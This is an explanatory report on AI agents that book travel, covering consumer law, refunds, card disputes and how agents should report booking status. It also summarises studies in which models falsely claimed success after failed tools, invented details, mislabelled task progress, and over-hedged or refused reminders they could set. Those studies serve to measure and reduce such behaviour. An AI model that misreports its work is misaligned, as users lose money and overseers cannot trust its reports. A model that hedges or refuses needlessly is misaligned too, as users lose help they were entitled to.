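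Whether a deployer becomes an organiser depends on how its agent sells the trip. A package needs at least two different types of travel service for the same trip and one of several links between them. The services qualify if, for example, the traveller selects them at a single point of sale before agreeing to pay, or someone offers them at a total price. Separate contracts and bills don't stop them from being a package. An agent that displays a flight and a hotel together and asks the user to approve 500 euros looks very much like a single point of sale, even if the airline and the hotel each charge the card.

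The deployer's best reply is that an organiser must sell packages or offer them for sale, while its agent only buys things for the traveller. This would be fairly persuasive for a tool like Muse, if Meta offered it in Europe, because it enters the user's own card details in other companies' forms. It would be less persuasive for a booking platform whose assistant picks from rooms the platform already sells. An organiser keeps its duties even if it declares that it is only an intermediary.

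A hotel that sold the room and the concert ticket together could also be a package organiser, even without selling a flight. Under the revised rules described below, a tourist service other than transport, accommodation or car hire counts towards a package if it makes up at least 25% of the combination's value or is an essential feature of it. The ticket is 80 of the 280 euros, or 29%, and the concert is presumably the reason for the trip.

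### What the 2026 revision changes

The EU revised these rules in its *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The directive took effect in May 2026, but member states have until September 2028 to adopt the new rules and will apply them from March 29, 2029. It doesn't bind the UK, whose package travel regulations came from the 2015 directive.

The new article 5a doesn't mention AI, but it seems well suited to agents that suggest extra bookings. Suppose an agent helping a user choose a flight also offers to book a hotel near the venue, and lists three with their prices. The user pays for the flight, then pays for one of the hotels in the same app ten hours later. Under article 5a, a trader that makes such an invitation must clearly say at the time that the two bookings won't form a package. If it doesn't, and the user buys both at the same point of sale within 24 hours,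 they do form a package and the trader becomes its organiser.

The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, define an invitation as anything that encourages or prompts the traveller to book a further service. An offer with specific prices is strong evidence of an invitation, but a general link to a hotel page isn't enough. Conversational agents tend to end an answer by suggesting a next step, so a deployer could become an organiser without intending to.

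Under another provision, linked bookings become a package if the first trader passes on data identifying the traveller and the traveller contracts with a second trader within 24 hours. The old rule required the first trader to pass on a name, payment details and an email address, which the EU's legislators found too narrow. But if the traveller's agent gives the same details to the airline and then to the hotel, the airline has passed on nothing, so the new rule, oddly, still doesn't seem to make the two bookings a package.

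The European Union also made several changes to what follows from package status:

- The organiser must refund the traveller within 14 days after the contract ends, without waiting for a request.
- An airline or hotel that cancels its part must repay the organiser within seven days, which helps the organiser to pay the traveller.
- The organiser can offer a voucher, but the traveller must expressly accept it. An agent shouldn't accept one just because its instructions let it handle routine messages.

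A trader that has agreed to arrange a package is also liable for errors made during the booking process, as it already was under the 2015 directive. That should cover an agent that books a hotel in the wrong Naples, unless the traveller caused the mistake. It is debatable whether a traveller flying to Rome who asks for "a hotel in Naples" has caused it, but the agent ignored the flight, which strongly suggested Naples in Italy.

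It is unclear whether any of these duties apply to the company behind an AI assistant. The law firm CMS writes in *The EU Package Travel Directive is no longer really about package holidays* that the revision doesn't directly answer who is responsible when an assistant combines the flights and hotels. CMS expects regulators to look for the business that designed the booking process, regardless of who signed the contracts. That prediction fits the direction of the changes, but a court would still have to find that the business was selling something.

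### Airline refunds and the name on the card statement

American airline rules identify the payer more clearly. The merchant of record must pay the refund, according to the Department of Transportation's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2024). Passengers can claim a refund if the airline cancels a flight or changes it significantly and they don't accept an alternative. Significant changes include a delay of three hours on a domestic trip or six on an international one, an extra connection, and a different airport.

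An airline that is the merchant of record must send the refund automatically, while a ticket agent, such as an online travel agency, has to pay only if the customer asks. The deadline is seven business days for credit cards and 20 calendar days for other payments. For a ticket agent, this period starts when the airline confirms that a refund is due, and the agent must pay even if the airline hasn't yet returned the money. Senator Rick Scott objects in a letter from his office that this puts an unsustainable burden on travel agencies, most of them small, because the fare goes straight to the airline. A deployer would face the same burden if it took payments itself.

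Federal law's definition of a ticket agent includes a business that holds itself out as arranging air travel. A deployer whose AI agent books flights could therefore be a ticket agent even when the airline charges the card. It wouldn't owe the refund in that case, but it would have other duties. The eCFR's *Unfair and deceptive practices of ticket agents* prohibits a ticket agent from representing that it has arranged a definite reservation when it has no binding commitment from an airline. So for flights, the law already distinguishes a request from a confirmed booking. A deployer whose AI agent only links to the airline's website, as Google's AI Mode does with fares, is less clearly arranging travel.

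An airline that changes a flight must tell passengers about the change, their right to a refund and any alternative. It can set a deadline for accepting a new flight, then cancel the reservation and refund the fare if the passenger doesn't reply in time. Under the FTC's rule for short delays, by contrast, an order stands if the customer doesn't reply. If an agent overlooks the airline's email, the passenger could lose a seat they would have kept, perhaps on the last flight that reached the concert in time.

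The regulation's text can also mislead an agent about what airlines will pay. It defines a cancelled flight by its flight number, so a flight that leaves on time under a new number counts as cancelled. The Department of Transportation's *Notification of enforcement discretion* says the department won't enforce the refund requirement in such cases while it rewrites the definition. An agent that had read only the regulation would tell the user to expect a refund that the airline can probably refuse.

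An airline refund covers the fare, but not the cost of an unused hotel room. Cudahy (2026) reports in *DOT delays rule change on airline maintenance delays* that regulations starting in 2027 may also make it harder for passengers to recover other expenses after mechanical disruptions.

When someone books at least a week before departure, a US airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel for free within 24 hours, according to the eCFR. This weakens the case for always booking the flight last. An agent could buy a nonrefundable fare on Monday morning, try to book the hotel and the concert that afternoon, and cancel the flight if either booking fails. The rule applies to airlines, so an agent that buys through a booking site should check the site's terms first.

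### Disputing the charge

If the company that should repay the user doesn't, the user can bring either of two complaints to the bank that issued the card. In a non-delivery dispute, the user accepts having agreed to the purchase but says the supplier didn't perform. In a claim of unauthorised use, the user says nobody with authority made the purchase, so it doesn't matter whether the supplier performed.

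Three failures of the hotel booking show how the complaints differ:

- The hotel confirms the booking, takes 200 euros and gives the room to someone else. This is non-delivery. Claiming that the purchase was unauthorised would be false, and might damage a good case.
- A thief gets into the user's account and has the agent book a suite. This is unauthorised use, even if the suite is ready and waiting.
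- The agent books the wrong Naples and the user approves the charge without noticing. The hotel in Florida is willing to perform, and the user said yes, so neither complaint fits well.

The hardest case is an agent that uses a card the user gave it to buy something the user told it not to buy. US credit card rules treat a purchase as authorized if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a bank can argue that handing over the card gave the agent at least apparent authority.

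If a merchant doesn't deliver goods or services as agreed, federal law treats the credit card charge as a billing error. The user must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. This deadline can pass before a trip paid for months ahead, although card networks' own rules often count from the date the supplier should have performed. Federal law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. For debit cards, it protects against unauthorised transfers but not against a merchant's failure to deliver, so the user depends on the card network or the bank for protection when a merchant doesn't deliver.

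In Britain, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes credit card lenders jointly liable for a supplier's breach of contract on items costing over £100 and up to £30,000. This protection requires a direct enough link between the lender, the customer and the supplier. An agent may break that link by booking through a platform that takes the payment itself, so choosing the cheapest booking may leave the user less protected.

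Card companies may in time cover agents' mistakes as a separate category. According to a list of advice from the head of an identity-security company, published by Kiplinger in November 2026, only American Express offered protection against incorrect purchases by AI. At an industry conference that month, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This would put the cost on the company best able to prevent the error, but so far it is one official's opinion.

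The table compares the main remedies and applies each to a traveller whose hotel gave away a prepaid room.

| Remedy | Who pays | How soon | Does it help this traveller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merchandise rule | The seller | Seven working days after cancellation | No, it covers only goods |
| EU and UK delivery rules | The seller | Without undue delay after the buyer ends the contract | No, they cover only goods |
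| EU package travel rules | The organiser | 14 days after the contract ends | Yes, if the room was in a package; the organiser must also offer an alternative |
| US airline refund | The merchant of record | Seven business days for credit cards, 20 calendar days otherwise | No, the flight still ran |
| US credit card dispute for non-delivery | The card issuer, which usually recovers the money from the merchant | Within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days | Yes |
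| US claim of unauthorised credit card use | The card issuer | The same | No, the traveller approved the booking |

For an American who booked the trip in three parts, the card dispute is the only remedy in the table that helps, apart from an ordinary claim against the hotel for breach of contract. The dispute recovers the price of the room but not the extra cost of another room that night.

### What a payment mandate can prove

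Disputes over agents' purchases are hard to settle because each company sees only part of what happened. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

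Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to supply this connection with digitally signed records called mandates. A signature lets anyone check who signed the record and whether someone has altered it since. The version that Google published in September 2025 had three kinds:

- An intent mandate records what the user asked for and the limits on it, such as two nights near the venue for no more than 200 euros. It lets an agent buy while the user is away.
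- A cart mandate records the exact purchase, here the hotel, the dates and the price. The merchant signs it to commit to those terms, and the user signs to approve them.
- A payment mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

Signed mandates would help in several of the disputes above. In the shirt case, there would be no mandate to buy, so a shop that required one would refuse the order. A hotel that had signed a cart mandate for 200 euros would struggle to deny agreeing to that price. But if the user had signed for a hotel in Naples, Florida, the mandate would mostly help the hotel. The user's best evidence that the agent had made the mistake would then be an intent mandate that named Italy.

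None of the three mandates can show whether the guest got the room, because the parties sign them all before the guest arrives. A bank might still treat the signatures as settling the whole dispute, even though a user who reports non-delivery isn't denying that they approved the payment. To establish whether the supplier delivered, the bank needs evidence such as a courier's delivery record or the hotel's check-in log.

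Luitel argues that reliable records would also need task-specific limits and a check before each action the agent takes. Otherwise, an agent might rely on access the user granted weeks earlier for a different task. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the final outcome across the different companies' systems.

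Even such a chain would depend on somebody recording the outcome truthfully. A courier with no stake in the sale usually records whether a parcel arrived, but a hotel keeps its own log and has an interest in marking a guest it turned away as a no-show. That guest would do well to get a note from the front desk and keep the receipt for wherever they slept instead.

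## How should an agent word a commitment?

An agent should tell the user what each supplier has done, and claim no more than its evidence supports. This can be hard because another company's software may return "completed" before the hotel has accepted the booking. An agent can also hedge so much that the user can't tell a confirmed room from a pending one.

### Matching the words to the evidence

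The table applies the seven states of an order to the weekend trip. Harbour Hotel, the booking site StayFinder and all the reference numbers are fictional.

| State | Evidence the agent needs | It may say | It may not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | An acknowledgement that the order arrived | "I've sent Harbour Hotel an order for Friday and Saturday night. It has promised an answer by six. Please don't buy a nonrefundable flight before then." | "Your hotel is booked." |
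| Held | A hold reference and an expiry time | "Harbour Hotel is holding a room until noon tomorrow, hold H204. You'll lose it unless you approve the 200 euros by then." | "You've got a room." |
| Confirmed | A reference that somebody can look up in the hotel's records | "Harbour Hotel has confirmed Friday and Saturday night, reference 58213. You pay 200 euros at the desk and can cancel free until six on Thursday." | "Your room is guaranteed." |
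| Paid | A receipt or charge that names the merchant | "StayFinder has charged your card 200 euros, order SF7731. Harbour Hotel hasn't confirmed the room yet, so please wait before buying the flight." | "It's paid, so you're all set." |
| Fulfilled | The user's word, or the hotel's record of the stay | "Harbour Hotel's records show that you checked in on Friday." | "Your stay went smoothly." |
| Definitely failed | A clear refusal | "Harbour Hotel is full on Friday and turned down the order. You have no room there. Shall I try the Station Hotel?" | "There was a problem with your booking." |
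| Unknown | A record of the order, with no evidence of the result | "I ordered a room at Harbour Hotel at 14:05 and got no answer. You may have a booking and a 200-euro charge. Please don't book another room yet." | "The booking failed." |

The permitted sentences name the supplier because the user may need to phone it or recognise it on a card statement. A user who has heard only of Harbour Hotel might dispute a genuine charge from StayFinder. The message should also identify which company issued the reference number, since the hotel's front desk may not recognise StayFinder's order number.

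If something still has to happen, the message should state what happens next and who is responsible for it. In the table, the responsible party is always the hotel or the user, so an agent that stops running after each turn could use the same sentences. "I'll check at six" would be an empty commitment unless the agent could schedule the check, which it should do in the same turn.

The warnings identify the decision the user might get wrong. "Subject to confirmation" is accurate, but the traveller must still work out that buying the flight is the risky step. "Guaranteed" is wrong even for a confirmed room, unless the deployer will pay when an overbooked hotel turns the guest away.

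### What "completed" means in the protocols

An agent often learns the state of an order from a status field. Three open standards for agents define such fields, and all three include a "completed" status.

Agent2Agent lets one agent hand a task to another. Version 1.0, which became final in March 2026, gives a task one of nine states (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). If the user's agent asks StayFinder's agent to arrange the room, it can follow the task's state and collect the results, but it can't see the other agent's tools or plan. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "completed" as meaning that the task has finished successfully. If StayFinder's agent treats sending the order as its whole task, it can correctly return "completed" while the hotel is still deciding.

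"Failed" needs similar care because the error that ended the task may have come after the hotel made the booking. The protocol also has a state for a task in an "unknown or indeterminate state", but Ghumare explains that it exists only because the data format needs a zero value. An agent therefore can't count on the protocol to flag an unknown outcome, such as when a reply is lost. The other agent may also reply with an ordinary message and no task, in which case there is no status to read.

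Terms may also change after an agent finishes a task. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that a successful check of one offer doesn't cover a revised one. If an agent checks that cancellation is free and the hotel then sends new terms, "I've checked, and you can cancel free" may no longer be true of the room the user is booking.

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* names Stripe, OpenAI and Meta as the creators of the second standard, which covers purchases. To complete a purchase, the merchant creates an order in its own system and returns the status "completed" with a link. The order then has its own status, and the protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API*, which defines the updates that merchants send afterwards, lists "created" and "manual review" separately from "confirmed". A completed checkout can therefore lead to an order that nobody has confirmed. The confirmation number is also optional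 in the protocol's *Checkout* reference, so an agent may receive "completed" with only an order ID.

The third standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, is backed by Google, Shopify and others and gives "completed" a stronger meaning. Its *Checkout Capability* defines the word to mean that the business has placed the order, and requires the business to then send a confirmation email. But a completed checkout can never change. In an example from Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)*, a shop cancels and refunds an item shortly after the customer orders it. The checkout would still show "completed". Some businesses may delete the checkout record after a while, so a later "not found" doesn't mean that the order never existed.

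An agent that wants to know whether an order still stands should read the order record. Shopify's *Order MCP* describes a tool that fetches the order's current state on demand. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Order Capability* separates the record's "expectations", which are promises to the buyer about delivery, from its "events", which are things that have happened. The agent's wording should keep this distinction, using "the shop expects to deliver on Thursday" for an expectation and "the courier delivered it on Thursday" for an event.

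| Standard | Status | What it establishes | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | Task completed | The other agent finished its task | The hotel's acceptance |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Checkout completed | The merchant created an order | The merchant's confirmation |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Checkout completed | The business placed the order | News of a later cancellation |
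| Universal Commerce Protocol | Item processing | The order is confirmed | Delivery of any of the goods |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Item fulfilled | The customer has all the goods | Nothing about delivery |

An agent can also be too cautious, as the fourth row shows. In everyday English, an order that is "processing" sounds as if the shop might still refuse it. Under Google's rules, a shop sends that status immediately after confirming the order, and the status means only that Google has no record of a delivery yet. An agent that told the user the order was pending would be understating what it knew.

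The statuses for shopping don't suit hotels well, because a hotel doesn't ship anything. Google has announced a version of the protocol for lodging, and Handa's slides, *Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026), list bookings among the planned features. Existing reservation systems have more suitable terms. Some hotels accept bookings only on request. In SAP Concur's *Hotel Service Change Notification v4*, a booking at such a hotel is "pending" until the supplier confirms it, and then "reserved". "Pending" has the same meaning in Engine's *Protocol Documentation*. In the reservation system SynXis, "confirmed" means that the hotel has blocked the room for the guest. SynXis also marks a reservation "ignored" if it is still pending when the hotel chain's time limit runs out. That word alone would probably baffle travellers, who need to hear that the request has lapsed and they have no room.

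The same status word means different things in different suppliers' systems, so a language model shouldn't have to interpret it each time. The deployer can write a small table for each supplier that converts each status into one of the seven states. Any status missing from the table should count as unknown.

### Making the agent state its evidence

A deployer can also require the model to set out its evidence in a fixed format. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, using 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed. For example, a web page hadn't loaded, an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. The researchers gave the model the user's request and the failed result. They also specified what evidence a legitimate answer to each task would need, but didn't show this to the model. They counted a claim as unsupported if it depended on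 evidence the model hadn't received.

Six models answered every task twice under each of three instructions, producing 3,600 replies for people to label. The baseline instruction asked only for an accurate and helpful reply. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose the limitation and suggest a next step. The third required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

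| Instruction | False success | Invented details | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Be transparent | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Four fields | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The false success rate fell by about 22 percentage points from the first row to the last, with a 95% interval of 16 to 28. The plain instruction cut the rate from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model exceeded 2%.

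The baseline rate is much higher than the rate of false reports on ordinary requests. A fifth of the tasks used neutral wording, and the rest put some kind of pressure on the model. Among the first three models tested, false success reached 85% on tasks that forced a choice and was also common when the user wanted the failure concealed. It was close to zero on the other tasks, including urgent ones. The forced-choice tasks alone contributed 17 of the 28.5 percentage points in these models' overall rate. Each kind of pressure was tested on different tasks, so the comparison can't prove that the wording caused the errors.

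Travellers ask forced-choice questions, and it is reasonable to ask "Is the hotel booked, yes or no?" before buying a flight. An agent should be free to answer "not yet" or "I don't know", and a deployer could explicitly allow both answers in its instructions.

For bookings, the more serious limit is that no tool in the experiment worked. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether the four fields would make a model doubt a real success. The experiment by Sethi and colleagues, which tested a required status line, has the same gap. A model that must fill in a "limitation" field every time may find something to put there even when the hotel has confirmed the room. The benchmark also leaves out partial success, which is normal for a trip with three bookings.

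The format changed the wording, rules and layout together, so nobody knows which part helped. The people labelling the replies could also recognise the four fields, and the researchers report no check of whether two people would have given the same labels. Even so, the format is easy to add, and it had a large effect on every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely reported false success to begin with. If ordinary software filled in the status and evidence fields from the supplier's reply, the model would have less to get wrong. For the weekend trip, the agent should use a separate set of fields for each booking.

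### When hedging hides the answer

A deployer could avoid nearly all false claims by ending every message with "please verify with the supplier", but users could not then tell a confirmed room from a pending one. A traveller who phoned the hotel each time would get little from having an agent. Most people would probably stop reading the warning and miss it when it mattered. Tang and colleagues saw a related problem when their capability card led models to refuse requests for reminders they could have set.

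Merchants may need some warnings to stand out. The Universal Commerce Protocol lets a business mark a warning as a "disclosure", which the agent's platform must show next to the item concerned and may not hide, but the customer may be able to dismiss an ordinary notice. A booking agent could make the same distinction by putting "nonrefundable" beside the price and routine advice at the end.

People interpret words such as "probably" and "likely" differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what such phrases meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numerical range beside the words brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

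An agent that says a hotel will "likely" accept a booking may not have told the user enough to decide when to buy a flight. Suppose a nonrefundable flight costs 300 euros now and will cost 340 once the hotel has replied, and the user wouldn't travel without the room. If *p* is the chance that the hotel accepts, buying now loses 300 × (1 − *p*) euros on average, and waiting loses 40 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 88%. If "likely" means 95%, the user should buy now, because the expected loss is 15 euros, against 38 for waiting. If it means 70%, the user should wait, because buying now loses 90 euros on average and waiting loses 28.

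A probability helps only if there is evidence for it. A booking site's records might show that Harbour Hotel accepted 19 of its last 20 requests for a weekend, and an agent could say that. An agent with no such record would be guessing, and "95%" would make the guess look like a measurement. An agent also shouldn't give a probability for something it can look up. If the hotel's records show the booking, the agent should say "the hotel has confirmed" rather than "there's a 97% chance that you have a room".

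Deployers may lose little of the user's trust if their agent admits uncertainty in specific terms. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a statistic reduced people's trust only slightly, while adding a vague verbal statement that the figure could be higher or lower reduced it more. The study tested facts such as unemployment figures, not bookings, but it suggests that a specific message ("the hotel has promised an answer by six") would also reduce trust less than a vague one.

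Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedging by an AI system in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), where 404 people answered medical questions with help from a simulated search assistant. When the assistant said it wasn't sure, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Hedging can therefore protect users from an assistant's mistakes by making them rely on it less, but that would only hurt them when the agent has a valid confirmation.

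### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models not to mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding facts that would change the user's understanding. It also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

Under this ranking, hedging about a confirmed room is rightly a much smaller fault than announcing a room that doesn't exist. If the agent has no evidence either way, "I don't know whether the hotel accepted the order" is a confident right answer, even though it may sound like a hedge.

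Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) deals more directly with reports of work. It asks the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do, about how confident it is, and about any mistakes it made. It also discourages deliberate vagueness, which would rule out "there was a problem with your booking" when the agent knows that the hotel is full. Businesses that deploy Claude may restrict what it discusses, but may not make it give users false information that could deceive them. StayFinder could therefore stop its agent from recommending rival sites, but could not make it describe pending rooms as confirmed.

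Neither document defines "booked", so a deployer still has to supply something like the wording table. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 with dishonest instructions also showed that publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it.

### Rewriting messages about the trip

Suppose the hotel has confirmed, the agent has given the user a link for the flight, and it is still queuing for the concert ticket. It writes, "Great news! Your weekend is all booked." Only one of the three bookings exists. A better message would be:

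> "Harbour Hotel has confirmed Friday and Saturday night, reference 58213, and you can cancel free until six on Thursday. I don't have a concert ticket yet and am still in the queue. You haven't bought the flight. I'd wait for the ticket first, because the 300-euro fare is nonrefundable."

In another case, StayFinder's software has returned "completed", but the hotel accepts bookings only on request and hasn't answered. The agent, which can't run again until the user writes, says, "Your booking is complete! I'll let you know if anything changes." The first sentence misreads the status and the second is an empty commitment. It could instead say:

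> "StayFinder has your order, number SF7731, but Harbour Hotel hasn't accepted it. StayFinder will email you when the hotel answers. I can't check on my own, so message me after six if you've heard nothing. Please don't buy the flight yet."

The agent may promise StayFinder's email only if StayFinder has said that it sends one.

Later, the venue confirms the concert ticket and takes payment. The agent has the reference but writes, "It looks like your ticket may have been booked, but I can make mistakes, so please check all the details with the venue." The user now has to phone the venue about something the agent already knows. This message is shorter and more useful:

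> "The venue has confirmed one ticket for Saturday at eight, reference K5519, and charged your card 80 euros. It's nonrefundable."

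## When should an agent update the user?

An agent should update the user when something they are relying on changes, or when they are about to lose an option because they haven't heard anything. Research from the early 1990s on how people and machines act together explains why agents should report changes. It is less helpful when an order is still pending and the agent has no news, but the user's alternatives may be running out.

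### The duty to inform

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of one driver leading another until the second knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends only to do their own part. A leader who realises they don't know the route has no reason to go on leading and can drive off without a word. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may assume the follower now knows the way and carry on alone. Even considerate drivers can misread each other like this, because each knows the other might have privately given up.

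The paper's solution is a joint commitment that private discoveries don't dissolve. Take the goal that the user has a room on Friday. Each party to the commitment must be in one of three positions:

- It doesn't believe the goal has been achieved, and wants it to be.
- It believes the goal has been achieved, and wants both parties to know.
- It believes the goal is impossible, and wants both parties to know.

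Levesque and colleagues prove that a party who privately learns that the goal has been achieved or is impossible acquires a new commitment to make this known to the other. According to Jennings's review *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) extends this duty to a goal that has lost its purpose. For example, if the user's meeting moves and they no longer want the trip, they should tell the agent.

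The proof depends on how the paper defines joint commitment, so it can't establish that an agent owes its user anything. The practical reason to adopt the rule is that a user who can count on hearing about success and failure can take silence to mean the agent is still trying. Without the rule, silence could also mean that the hotel has already refused.

The theory assumes that news always reaches the user. But if an agent posts "Harbour Hotel is full" in an app that the user doesn't open until Friday, the user won't know until then. For news this important, the agent should ask for a reply and, if none comes, try a second channel, such as a text message.

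### Five reasons to send an update

| Event | Why the user needs to know | When to say so |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | They can buy the flight and stop looking for rooms | Immediately |
| Changed terms | The hotel now wants 230 euros, and the user agreed to 200 | Before accepting |
| Missed deadline | The hotel promised an answer by six and hasn't given one | Just after six |
| Failure | They have no room and may want another | Immediately |
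| Silence that costs options | Another hotel's offer is about to close | Early enough for the user to act |

In the theory, confirmation means the goal has been achieved, and failure means it has become impossible. Changed terms are a kind of failure too, because the room at 200 euros is no longer available even if a similar one is. When a deadline passes, something the agent told the user has turned out to be wrong, and the user may still be planning around it. American law already requires sellers of goods to tell buyers about some delays.

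The last row goes beyond the theory, since nobody has learned anything about the goal. The user may correctly infer that the order is still pending but not know that the alternative closes at six. If the agent knows this, that is worth reporting even though the hotel hasn't replied.

### Working out the latest useful time

Suppose Harbour Hotel hasn't answered, the agent can book the Station Hotel until 18:00, and the user needs two hours to read a message and respond. News that the first order is still pending is then due by 16:00. In general:

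latest useful time = time the option closes − time the user needs − time the agent needs to act

If booking the Station Hotel takes the agent ten minutes, it should send the message by 15:50. Just before sending it, perhaps at 15:45, the agent should check the first order in case that hotel has answered.

Harbour Hotel had promised an answer by six. An agent that waited for that deadline to pass would report the delay just as the alternative disappeared. The supplier's deadline is therefore a poor guide to when the user needs to hear something. A timely message might be:

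> "Harbour Hotel still hasn't answered. I can book the Station Hotel instead, with free cancellation, if you tell me by 17:50. Shall I?"

If this user answers within two hours nine times out of ten, a message sent two hours before a decision is needed will get a late reply one time in ten. The agent could write earlier, or ask for permission in advance when it places the first order: "If Harbour Hotel hasn't answered by 17:45, may I book the Station Hotel?" If the user says yes any time before then, the agent won't need a quick reply later. The free cancellation matters because Harbour Hotel might still accept, which would leave the user with two rooms.

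When several options are closing, the agent should time its update by the earliest one. If the airfare also goes up at 17:00 and the user would need two hours to decide, the agent should send one message about both the fare and the hotel by 15:00.

### The cost of too many messages

If an agent reported every half hour to avoid this arithmetic, most of its reports would be useless. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Harbour Hotel will refuse, and a room found after six would cost 80 euros more than the cancellable room at the Station Hotel. If the user responds to a message at 15:50 by reserving the cancellable room, the message saves them 24 euros on average (0.30 × 80). Earlier messages at 14:30, 15:00 and 15:30 would save nothing more, since the user can still reserve the room at 15:50. The user would also learn to ignore the agent's messages.

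Jennings similarly says that software agents should tell only those a change is likely to affect. One of his sample rules is for systems with limited capacity for messages. Under this rule, an agent that drops a commitment always tells those whose work can't go ahead without it. The agent tells those who would merely have benefited only if the channel isn't overloaded. For the weekend trip, the flight depends on the hotel, so a refusal from the hotel justifies interrupting the user, while a change in its breakfast hours can wait for a daily summary.

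Studies of queues suggest that people value an estimate of their wait. In a field experiment at an urban emergency department, patients who received a personal estimate reported higher satisfaction, though the effect varied widely with the length of the estimated wait. But an estimate also creates an expectation. *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time*, which uses data from a call centre, found that each minute beyond the announced wait raised the rate at which callers gave up by as much as 52%.

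That figure doesn't come from an experiment, and someone on hold is more impatient than someone waiting a day for a hotel. It still suggests that right after a missed deadline is a bad time to stay silent. Giving up can also cause more trouble for a traveller than for a caller, because the traveller may book a room elsewhere while the agent's first order is still pending.

A deployer could run an experiment to find out what its users need. Yu, Zhang and Zhou (2022), in *Delay Information in Virtual Queues*, randomly assigned neutral, optimistic or pessimistic waiting times to 1,425,745 rides on a ride-sharing platform and studied when customers gave up. The design varied the first estimate and how often customers saw it change. A booking company could likewise randomly vary the times it quotes for a hotel's reply and how often users see them change, then count how many users book elsewhere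 or turn off notifications.

### Whether agents know how far they have got

An update sent at the right time is useful only if it is accurate. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, September 2026) tested whether agents can say what stage a task has reached. The researchers used the telecom part of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: gathering information, about to act, changed something but not finished, or nothing left to do. They worked out the right label by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation.

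GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled the task's stage correctly at 90.6% to 99.4% of checkpoints before they had acted and at 87.3% to 88.9% after the task was complete, but at only 5.8% to 11.5% in the middle of the task. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels were for a stage before the agent had changed anything, and the rest were for a completed task.

Advani found that false success was rare in telecom. These results are compatible with that finding, because most of the errors understated what the agent had done. Understatement can still hurt a traveller. If an agent says "I'm about to order the room" when it has already sent the order, the user may book another room.

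Newer models made their mistakes later in the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 labelled the stage correctly at 74% to 100% of mid-task checkpoints but only 48% to 64% of those after completion. (Astra's results count labels that it put in the wrong format.) Every wrong label after completion named an earlier stage. Some of these labels are defensible, because the benchmark treats a task as complete once the agent has handed the customer to a human, which one could reasonably dispute. Errors were also common when the customer hadn't yet said that the problem was solved.

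Wang and colleagues then wrote 12 scenarios about scheduling and customer support in which they could control each checkpoint. Most models' reports were again less reliable before the end of a task than at the end, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Adding a reminder to the prompt increased correct reporting by at most 9.3 points.

When Wang and colleagues took away a tool that an agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, even though the task was just as unfinished as before. They made both changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. An agent waiting for a hotel's answer is in much the same position, because it has no tool that can accept the booking and the remaining step belongs to someone else. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's progress reports against an independent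 record of the task wherever one exists. For the hotel booking, that would be the order's status in the supplier's system.

### Remembering to act later

An agent that is due to message the user at 15:50 also has to remember to do so, assuming it will be running then. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it by simulating a week in which an agent went about daily activities while keeping track of 81 tasks to do later, some at a set time and others when an event occurred. The agent could see the clock, the email inbox and nine other sources of information only if it chose to check them.

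The researchers tried eight models in eight setups. Their score falls both when an agent misses a task and when it does something that isn't due. The best setup let the agent switch its own periodic reminders on or off, and averaged 65.1% across the models. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with it. (The abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's score, but the paper's tables show that it is the average.)

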